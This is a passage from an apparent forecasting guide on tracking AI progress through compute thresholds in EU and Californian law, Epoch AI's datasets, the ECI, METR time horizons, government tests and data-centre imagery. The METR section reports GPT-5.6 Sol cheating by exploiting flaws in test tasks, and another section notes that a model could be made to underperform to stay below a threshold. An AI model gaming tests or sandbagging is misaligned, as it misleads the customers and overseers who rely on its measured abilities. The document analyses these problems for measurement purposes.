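In every row, the capability falls below the upper European trigger within about two years. But the last row is hard to believe over three years, since it implies that anyone with $640 could reproduce a model that cost $140 million to train. Catch-up rates are reasonable for the first few months after a capability appears, when followers are copying the leader. For longer forecasts, three- to sixfold with a wide interval is a safer assumption.

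### Some operations are worth more than others

Even a precise compute total combines operations that contribute very differently to capability. In a joint essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that the total was a decent proxy for capability when the EU drafted its law. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, then made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers now rely much more on post-training, which refines the pre-trained model, and particularly on reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason through problems.

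Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which they believe the firm built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. They estimate that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. However, part of the gain came from having o1 reason for longer when it answers, rather than from the extra training.

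DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a similar case. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller one. A forecaster who measured progress at OpenAI, the largest developer, by the training compute of its newest flagship would have recorded a decline when GPT-5 came out.

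The distortion may be largest during the changeover. The joint essay put growth in reasoning-training compute at roughly tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal. Soon afterwards, its growth must slow to match that of the firm's whole compute budget. Total compute then becomes a more consistent measure again, though of a different mix of training. Forecasters should record pre-training and post-training compute separately wherever a developer discloses both. Weighting them by value would be better still, but nobody has reliable weights.

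### What counts as training compute

A developer can also improve a model with compute that isn't counted in the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Including the teacher's own training would raise the compute figure to 103%. Both figures are useful, since training another student from an existing teacher takes only the 3%, while starting from nothing takes the full 103%.

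Synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, raises the same question. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Developers also train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The joint essay notes that the compute rules leave out reward models entirely, even though OpenAI researchers partly credited one for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

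Training compute totals differ in what they include. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European total covers all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning. California's total covers the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training but leaves out synthetic data.

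Suppose a developer spends compute on one model as follows:

| Use | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training and running reward models | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher model | 20 × 10^25 |

Epoch's method gives 7 × 10^25, the European categories listed above give 8.5 × 10^25, and counting every use gives 2.9 × 10^26. The first two totals are below the American trigger, and the third is nearly three times the trigger. A regulator's figure and an independent estimate could therefore differ by a fifth even when both are accurate, and a forecaster who corrected for the gap as self-reporting bias would be making a mistake. The difference cancels out of growth rates only if the mix of uses stays the same, and that mix is changing.

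Compute is even harder to count for combined models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. They recommend counting only the largest component's compute, which gives 10^25 FLOP rather than the total of 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, but say they had seen no sign of this.

The number of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is also an imprecise count of the models in the lower European tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and treat 10^23 FLOP only as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the rules if it only transcribes speech, and an unusually versatile model trained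 with less than 10^23 FLOP can be covered.

### Tools and compute at the time of use

Training compute also leaves out improvements made after training. The joint essay cites Claude Code, a programming product in which Anthropic's model can use outside tools and databases, and shows OpenAI's o3 scoring much higher with tools than without. More recently, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when only the harness changed. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model work longer on each one.

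Erben and colleagues would leave inference compute out of the trigger unless the developer uses it during training, since customers mostly decide how much to use for each answer. That is sensible for a rule aimed at developers, but no compute report will then cover one of the main sources of improvement. A capability forecast needs a separate estimate of its effect, preferably from tests that run the same model with and without tools.

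### How many models will pass the fixed lines

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed fixed triggers by the end of each year to 2028. They assumed that the world's total compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold and a historical rate of 6.3-fold. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the total to training released models, and for later years 30%. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found in Epoch's data for 2017 to 2023. The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

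| Year | Total above 10^25 by year end | Total above 10^26 by year end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This check is limited because they had used the same years to set up the method. The method also gave 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24. That is better evidence because they had left 2024 out of most of the fitting, although they did set that year's largest run to its recorded size. The medians are probably somewhat low, since Epoch's list of notable models leaves out many lesser-known ones.

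Other forecasts are much less certain. When Erben and colleagues extrapolated from Epoch's data, their intervals for the number of models above 10^25 on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007.

The stable 14 to 16 in the last column follows largely from one assumption, as a rough calculation shows. In the forecast, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use about 90% of all training compute. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is 39% as large as the largest. With s as the largest run's share of all training compute, the number of models in that band is about

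0.9 / (0.39 × s) = 2.3 / s

Kumar and Manning's middle value for s, the largest run's share of training compute, is 16%, which gives 15 models in the band. The formula no longer includes total compute, so this count stays the same however fast AI grows. It would fall to about eight if the share were 30% and rise to 46 if the share were 5%. The column therefore measures how concentrated frontier development is and doesn't help forecasters estimate the pace of progress.

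### Why the count misleads, and how to rebase it

The number of AI models above a fixed compute threshold rises with progress, but its growth rate misleadingly makes AI growth appear to slow sharply. In the forecast, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP nearly doubles in 2025 and grows by only 41% in 2028, even though the forecast assumes that total AI compute grows about fourfold every year.

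The reason is that each tenfold band of model sizes gains roughly the same number of models each year. The number of new models above the line is therefore about

models per band × number of bands between the line and the largest run

When compute grows by a constant factor each year, the largest run moves up by a constant fraction of a band, and the yearly additions rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage.

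Someone who has only the counts can reverse this calculation to estimate how fast the largest run is growing. The forecast's yearly additions above 10^25 are 22, 32, 40 and 48, which rise by an average of 8.7 a year. With 15 models per band, the implied growth of the largest run is 10^(8.7/15), or 3.8-fold a year. This is close to the forecast's own growth in training compute over the same period, which is 3.7-fold a year once the cut in training's share is included. Counts vary randomly and the number of models per band can change, so this method is a last resort for when nobody publishes compute figures.

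A list of models with their dates and estimated compute is much better, because a forecaster can recompute every count from it. To ask how close a model is to the frontier, divide its compute by that of the largest run at the time. To compare capability across years, convert its compute to the equivalent in a base year:

base-year equivalent = training compute × e^t

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP two years after the base year. If efficiency triples every year, the model is worth 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in base-year compute. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, it is worth 1.8 × 10^26. The choice of e alone determines whether the model crosses a 10^26 threshold, and the ratio between the two estimates doubles with each further year. To stop the error from building up, the forecaster can look each year for a new model of known compute that matches an old model's test score,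 and restart the calculation from there.

The list also protects against changes in the law. If the EU had raised its trigger from 10^25 to 10^26 at the end of 2026, the forecast's median number of models above it would have fallen from 77 to 24. Multiplying one count by a constant, as statisticians often do to join two versions of a price index, would not work here because the forecast ratio between the two counts drops from 3.2 at the end of 2026 to 2.0 at the end of 2028.

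### Alternatives to a fixed line

A relative trigger would be set at, for example, a tenth of the largest known run. It would cover a steady number of models, but Erben and colleagues point out that developers would have trouble planning around a changing threshold, and that leading firms could shift it by choosing what to disclose. It also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which may belong to an unreleased model. With 15 models in the band, a twofold error in that size would put four or five of them on the wrong side of the trigger.

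Triggers based on training cost drift in much the same way as compute triggers. Erben and colleagues cite a price decline of about 1.35-fold a year, so in three years a fixed budget buys 2.5 times as much compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grows at least 64-fold. Cost is also hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues put a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, the rental price DeepSeek assumed gives $14 million, and the Commission has said tens of millions of euros. Estimates vary with the date, the hardware and whether the total includes staff and experiments.

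The joint essay from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind suggests regulating organisations as another option. A trigger based on a company's revenue or research spending would use figures that accountants already check. A duty on the whole company could also cover its total research compute, including the experiments and unreleased models that a trigger for single training runs misses. Research spending would be a better basis than revenue because it would capture well-funded start-ups that California's revenue floor can miss. However, companies would need a common rule for which spending counts as AI research.

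Capability triggers measure what a model can do, which is what most people want to know. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines scores on several benchmarks into one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. A regulator could set a threshold on that number. The threshold would stay meaningful as efficiency rose, because a small model that scored well would also cross it.

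But developers can measure capability only after training. A capability threshold would also bring back the problems with developers' own test scores. A firm could make its model underperform to stay below the threshold, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once scores get close to the maximum. GPQA Diamond has nearly reached that point.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Joint Research Centre that would look at how many people use a model. Regular user figures would help with forecasts of adoption, but they would show little about the frontier, where the strongest model may have no outside users.

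The case for keeping compute triggers is mainly practical. Developers roughly allocate compute before training starts, auditors can examine it afterwards, and the same unit applies to every firm. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can usually be confident, one to three weeks before the main run begins, that the run will cross a trigger. No capability test could give such early notice. The models trained with the most compute will probably remain the most likely source of new capabilities, so regulators can still use a compute trigger to decide which models to examine, even if they can't use it to predict what those models will be able to do.

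Outsiders can audit compute only roughly. An auditor can compare the hardware-based total with 6 × N × D, but Erben and colleagues note that the two results can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 0.9 × 10^25 would therefore probably pass this check and avoid the upper European tier. Such audits are accurate enough to estimate a growth trend over several years, but not to determine whether a developer near the trigger has crossed it.

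The most useful arrangement for forecasting would combine two of these. A compute threshold would identify models early, and the developer of each model above it would then report scores on a fixed set of tests. The dates and compute totals would show how fast inputs are growing, and the scores would show what performance those inputs had produced. Neither European nor American law currently requires developers to publish this combination.

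### The official reviews

The EU can change its compute trigger without passing a new law. Article 51(3), in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as example reasons. Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the threshold, while more efficient hardware is an argument for raising it.

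Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold.

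Erben and colleagues recommended a trigger of 10^26, reviewed twice a year, to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They reasoned that compute was growing faster than efficiency, though they acknowledged that the measurements were uncertain. That is true at the threefold rate of efficiency growth estimated by Ho and colleagues, but not at Epoch's newer central estimate of sixfold. Their recommendation still holds, because a trigger meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise with compute regardless of efficiency, and the Commission can designate smaller models individually if they prove dangerous. A bigger problem is that 10^26 would itself soon be out of date. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026 and 47 a year later, though these totals include older models that may no longer be advanced.

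The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update. In May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* listed the threshold as "currently under review". The EU's July amendments to the AI Act left the duties for general-purpose models on their original schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Forecasters should keep using 10^25 until the Commission adopts a new figure, which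 they should expect to be higher.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend to the legislature whether to update them. The review covers both the 10^26 trigger and the revenue floor. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favour compute over capability tests, so a different number is more likely than a different kind of trigger. The department can only recommend changes, so the figure stays at 10^26 unless the legislature amends the law.

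## Judge the public datasets and outside tests

Much of what outsiders know about training compute comes from Epoch AI's database, which covered more than 3,700 models by November 2026, according to Epoch's *AI scaling* page. Epoch has no product that a high figure would help it sell. But its estimates can still be wrong, and they depend on what developers choose to disclose, so they need the same checks as the developers' reports.

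### Three ways to estimate undisclosed compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes three methods, including the familiar hardware method (chips × time × peak speed × utilisation) and operation count (6 × N × D). Utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, is typically 30–50% in large training runs. Epoch prefers the operation count when it has the inputs, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation.

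Few developers publish enough to use both methods. Meta did for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from April 2025. Its model card lists 17 billion active parameters, about 22 trillion tokens and 2.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the two methods give:

Operation count: 6 × 17 × 10^9 × 22 × 10^12 = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

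Hardware: 2.38 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The results differ by a factor of 1.5. They would agree if the chips had run at 26% of peak, a little below Epoch's typical range. The chip-hours may also include work that the token count leaves out, such as restarts after failures.

Both methods are easy to get wrong. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Entering all 400 billion would give 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 24 times too high and above the upper European trigger. The hardware method depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so assuming 8-bit training rather than 16-bit roughly doubles the estimate. Epoch counts an operation the same in either format, so some of the growth in its compute figures may come from developers switching to less precise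 arithmetic.

When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch can infer compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed compute from the model's score, combines the results from many benchmarks, and adjusts for anything known about the developer's hardware.

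A forecaster can't use these inferred figures to study how compute affects capability, because Epoch inferred them by assuming a relationship between the two. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those behind the curve. The model scores as well as an older one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch would infer 3 × 10^25, and the data wouldn't show the gain in efficiency. Inferred growth rates would also be too high. If true compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the compute inferred from a fixed curve grows 15-fold.

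Epoch reduces this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. It also warns users in its documentation to exclude inferred figures from any analysis of compute and benchmarks. Users can easily filter these figures out using the database's field for the estimation method.

### What the confidence labels allow

Each record in the database has a label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The label describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute figure can be more certain than its label indicates.

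Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-4's compute Speculative. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an AI newsletter, gives leaked figures of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. At 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second per chip and 30–50% utilisation, that comes to between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The range is less than a factor of two wide, but the main source of doubt is the second-hand reporting, which Epoch's estimate also relies on. The wide label allows for the possibility that the reports are wrong.

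For growth, the number of models and the years between them matter as much as the label. Let w be half the width of the label's interval, in orders of magnitude. If errors are independent, the 90% interval for yearly growth, also in orders of magnitude, is

two models, T years apart: ± √2 × w / T

n models, spread evenly over T years: ± √12 × w / (T × √n)

The table shows what a forecaster would find if true growth were fivefold a year and every model lay exactly on the trend.

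| Label | Two models, two years apart | Two models, five years apart | 40 models over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.2 to 11 | 3.6 to 6.9 | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| Likely | 1.0 to 25 | 2.6 to 9.6 | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Speculative | 0.4 to 57 | 1.9 to 13 | 3.6 to 6.9 |

Two Speculative estimates made two years apart can't show that compute rose. But forty of them over six years measure growth as well as two Confident estimates made five years apart, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

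Epoch AI's own trend estimates have intervals of about this width. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI also found that the length of training runs grew 1.4-fold a year across 38 models, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

These intervals are too narrow if the models share an error that changes over time. Overestimating utilisation by the same factor for every model leaves the slope unchanged, but an error that affects only recent models changes it. If estimates for the second half of the six years were all three times too high, fivefold growth would look like 6.6-fold. Adding more models with the same error would narrow the interval without correcting the growth estimate.

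The choice of models can also create a shared error. Epoch fits its compute trend to models that were among the five largest when they came out. This cut-off rises with the frontier, so it avoids the truncation that a fixed trigger causes. But a model can enter the top five because Epoch overestimated its compute. If ten models had used the same compute and all had Speculative estimates, Epoch would overestimate the five that looked largest by a factor of nearly five on average. With Confident estimates, the factor would be 1.7. So if the estimates get less certain from year to year, the top-five trend overstates growth.

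### Developers disclose less than they did

Estimates have probably become less certain because developers now disclose less about their largest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

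Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition revised its criteria for the first time. It also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored in the bottom half, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out. The new criteria might partly explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, but the added companies can't. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. Much of the earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, came from reports that companies wrote for the index.

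A forecaster shouldn't use the 18-point drop as a measure of how fast disclosure is declining. Individual cases that a change in scoring couldn't produce are better evidence. For example, Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but no compute figure in 2025.

Missing disclosures can also create false trends. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, reported parameter counts stay near one trillion for three years. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing parameter counts for several of their largest models, so the plateau may mean only that the firms still reporting weren't building larger models. Without parameter and token counts, Epoch also can't estimate training compute by counting operations, its preferred method, for the models that matter most to frontier forecasts.

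### Closed models of 2026

Epoch AI appears to have published almost no compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. In July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still that of Grok 4, a year-old model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The newest entries on its *Publications* page, which run to 18 November, include no training-compute estimate for an individual closed model. Its database may contain some, so a forecaster who needs one should look up the model's row and check both the label and the estimation method.

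If fivefold growth had continued, the largest run in July 2026 would have been about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch's data can't show whether anyone did a run that large. Grok 4 may have remained the largest run in the data for so long because growth slowed, or because developers stopped disclosing enough for anyone to estimate a larger one. A forecaster who uses the fivefold trend for 2026 is therefore extrapolating, even though Epoch updated the dashboard on 5 November.

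Others have tried to fill the gap with the hardware method. An estimate under the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that Anthropic trained its Mythos model on 300 megawatts of chips, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, which could together perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about half of what the fivefold trend implies. But the power, duration, utilisation and number format are all assumptions, so even a careful estimate of this kind deserves a Speculative interval.

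Epoch AI now puts more work into estimates for whole companies. Its AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers. Epoch also found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These figures are of some use for judging whether a training trend can continue, but they don't show how much compute went into any one model.

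Developers sometimes volunteer new data. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal perplexity figures and proposed perplexity as a common metric for the industry. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is e raised to the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but objects that perplexity measures only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar values despite coming out almost three years apart. He also objects that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, each with a total surprise of 500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average surprise per token is 2.0 and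 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing total surprise by the number of characters would fix this, but developers would still have to use the same test text. Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's measurements on models it hasn't released.

### How a model gets into the dataset

Epoch's list of notable models is a selection, and the rules for it affect any count of models. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

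- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the most expensive model's cost if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- comparable importance, in the judgement of Epoch's staff

The cost threshold rises with the training cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $500 million, a new model would need to cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone. A $2 million model could therefore have qualified in an earlier year but not now. A paper may take years to reach the citation threshold of 5,000, and Epoch AI gives a lower threshold of 1,000 on another page. Anyone comparing counts should take them from a single download of the database, not from reports published in different years.

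Counts for recent periods also start too low. Epoch aims to add the most prominent models within days and major ones within two weeks, but lesser-known models can take months. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025 in the data as of February 2026, slightly fewer than for 2024. Later additions could reverse that fall, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown.

Coverage is weakest among smaller models. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. The list is therefore useful for forecasting the largest models but poorly suited to counting the firms that can build a modest one.

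### One scale for many benchmarks

Compute estimates don't measure what the models can do. Benchmarks measure that directly, but Epoch AI reports that most become too easy within one to three years, so no single test covers a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page describes a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. With a third number, a, for how sharply scores rise with capability, the expected score is

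score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the calculation can place all the models and benchmarks on one scale, even if an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common.

Epoch updates the index fairly quickly. It published a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on 16 September 2026, 13 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. Its *Data Insights* page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's lead over Fable equals less than two months of progress at that rate. The overall score also doesn't show differences between fields, such as Fable's lead over Astra of 167 to 164 on software engineering.

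Epoch AI's simulations suggest that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could reveal a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. In that time, a doubling would add only 2.3 to 3.5 points to the usual trend, so the measurement has to be precise. It becomes less precise as scores approach the benchmarks' maximum. In a simplified model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

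Most of that difference comes from the formula. The slope of the curve is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the score. That product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score produces a 5.3 times larger error in the index at 95% than at 50%. Four points is more than three months of progress, enough to hide the early part of an acceleration. Combining many benchmarks helps if some of them are still hard. Epoch changed the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, partly to get better uncertainty estimates.

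A point on the index has no natural meaning. A rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170, and a straight line on this scale could be a curve on another. To make a forecast checkable, it helps to convert the index back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, using the curves Epoch AI publishes.

High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecast of automation based only on the ECI would miss that shortfall.

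### Time horizons and cheating

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

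A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the ECI is the better measure of general ability because it uses more data of more kinds, while METR's measure rewards consistency on long programming tasks. That seems right, but forecasts about automation often concern such tasks, and METR's horizon in hours is easier to relate to them.

METR's time horizon estimates take longer to be published. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May. It also has too few long tasks, and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set.

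Cheating causes a larger problem. METR obtained values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Counting those runs as failures gives 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The 71-hour value presumably comes from leaving them out.

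The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the scoring decision alone makes a difference equal to about 18 months of progress. For a forecast of what models can do at work, 11.3 hours is the best choice, since a customer gains nothing from a task that the model only appeared to finish. It may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs where it cheated could make the estimate too high, because if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the easier ones for it. The two higher values are also far beyond METR's 16-hour limit, so they show little except that the test had stopped measuring properly.

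A forecaster fitting a trend should use the same rule for handling cheating for every model. Switching between two models from the rule that gives 11.3 hours to the one that gives 71 hours would add 2.6 doublings unrelated to capability.

### Government tests and degrees of independence

Government testers focus on dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test, among other things, whether models can break into computer systems or help with biological weapons, and how well a developer's safeguards work. In 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and published their results on 19 November.

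The main weakness of these tests for forecasting is that the public sees only what the institutes publish. The institutes choose the models and may change the tasks, so two reports often can't be combined into a trend. The results are more useful for checking other estimates. For example, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, using a version of its index limited to cyber benchmarks, put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Because the two groups used different methods, their similar answers justify more confidence than either result alone.

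A test's independence depends partly on what the tester needs from the developer. CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek to test its open-weight models, because anyone can download them. It published its results on 30 September 2025, about six weeks after the newest of those models came out. For a closed model, a tester can buy ordinary access after release, but the developer can still limit how the tester uses the service. Testing before release requires the developer's agreement, and Wan and colleagues found that only some companies allow it.

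Early access shortens the reporting lag but can bias which results are published. If developers invite testers only when they expect a good result, the published tests will make models look safer than they are, even if every test is accurate. A forecaster should check whether the developer could refuse the test, set its conditions or hold back the findings.

A shared name can also make a company's figure look more independent than it is. According to a second-hand summary of Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's ECI with mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's, so a forecaster shouldn't plot them on the same line. According to the same summary, Epoch and METR both tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. When a pre-release result matters to a forecast, the best check is whether another group gets the same result from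 the version that customers can buy.

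## Use imagery, trade records and other intelligence methods

Outside testers need access to a model to measure it, and estimating its training compute requires figures that closed developers have mostly stopped publishing. The chips are harder to keep private because they are sold by suppliers, installed by hundreds of people, and housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. A forecaster can gather evidence of these sales, installations and buildings without the developer's help, but nearly all of it concerns how much computing the developer could have done rather than the computing it actually did.

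### Buildings, fans and permits

Satellites can photograph a data centre in any country without permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* prices such images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can identify the main halls, the substation and the rows of backup generators. The analyst needs a resolution finer than 30 centimetres to count the small fans on a chiller.

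The fans are useful because almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Cooling capacity therefore limits IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and uses it in this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and a permit document implied about 212 MW. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the estimates are within a factor of about 1.5.

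Misidentified equipment causes larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious outside fans.

Air-quality permits, which American data centres normally need for their diesel generators, provide a separate check. They give each generator's capacity, but many of the largest sites now have much less backup power than they use at peak. Permits also show what a developer plans before it builds, though plans change. Outside the United States, permits may not be online. Epoch compared six estimates from different kinds of evidence for the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, and they ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

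Utility records can miss power that a company generates itself. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, cites a Memphis utility document showing that xAI's first Colossus site received 150 MW from the grid, with another 150 MW requested. But the gas turbines for the second site, Colossus 2, are across the state line in Mississippi, so a forecaster who looked only at the Memphis grid would have missed them.

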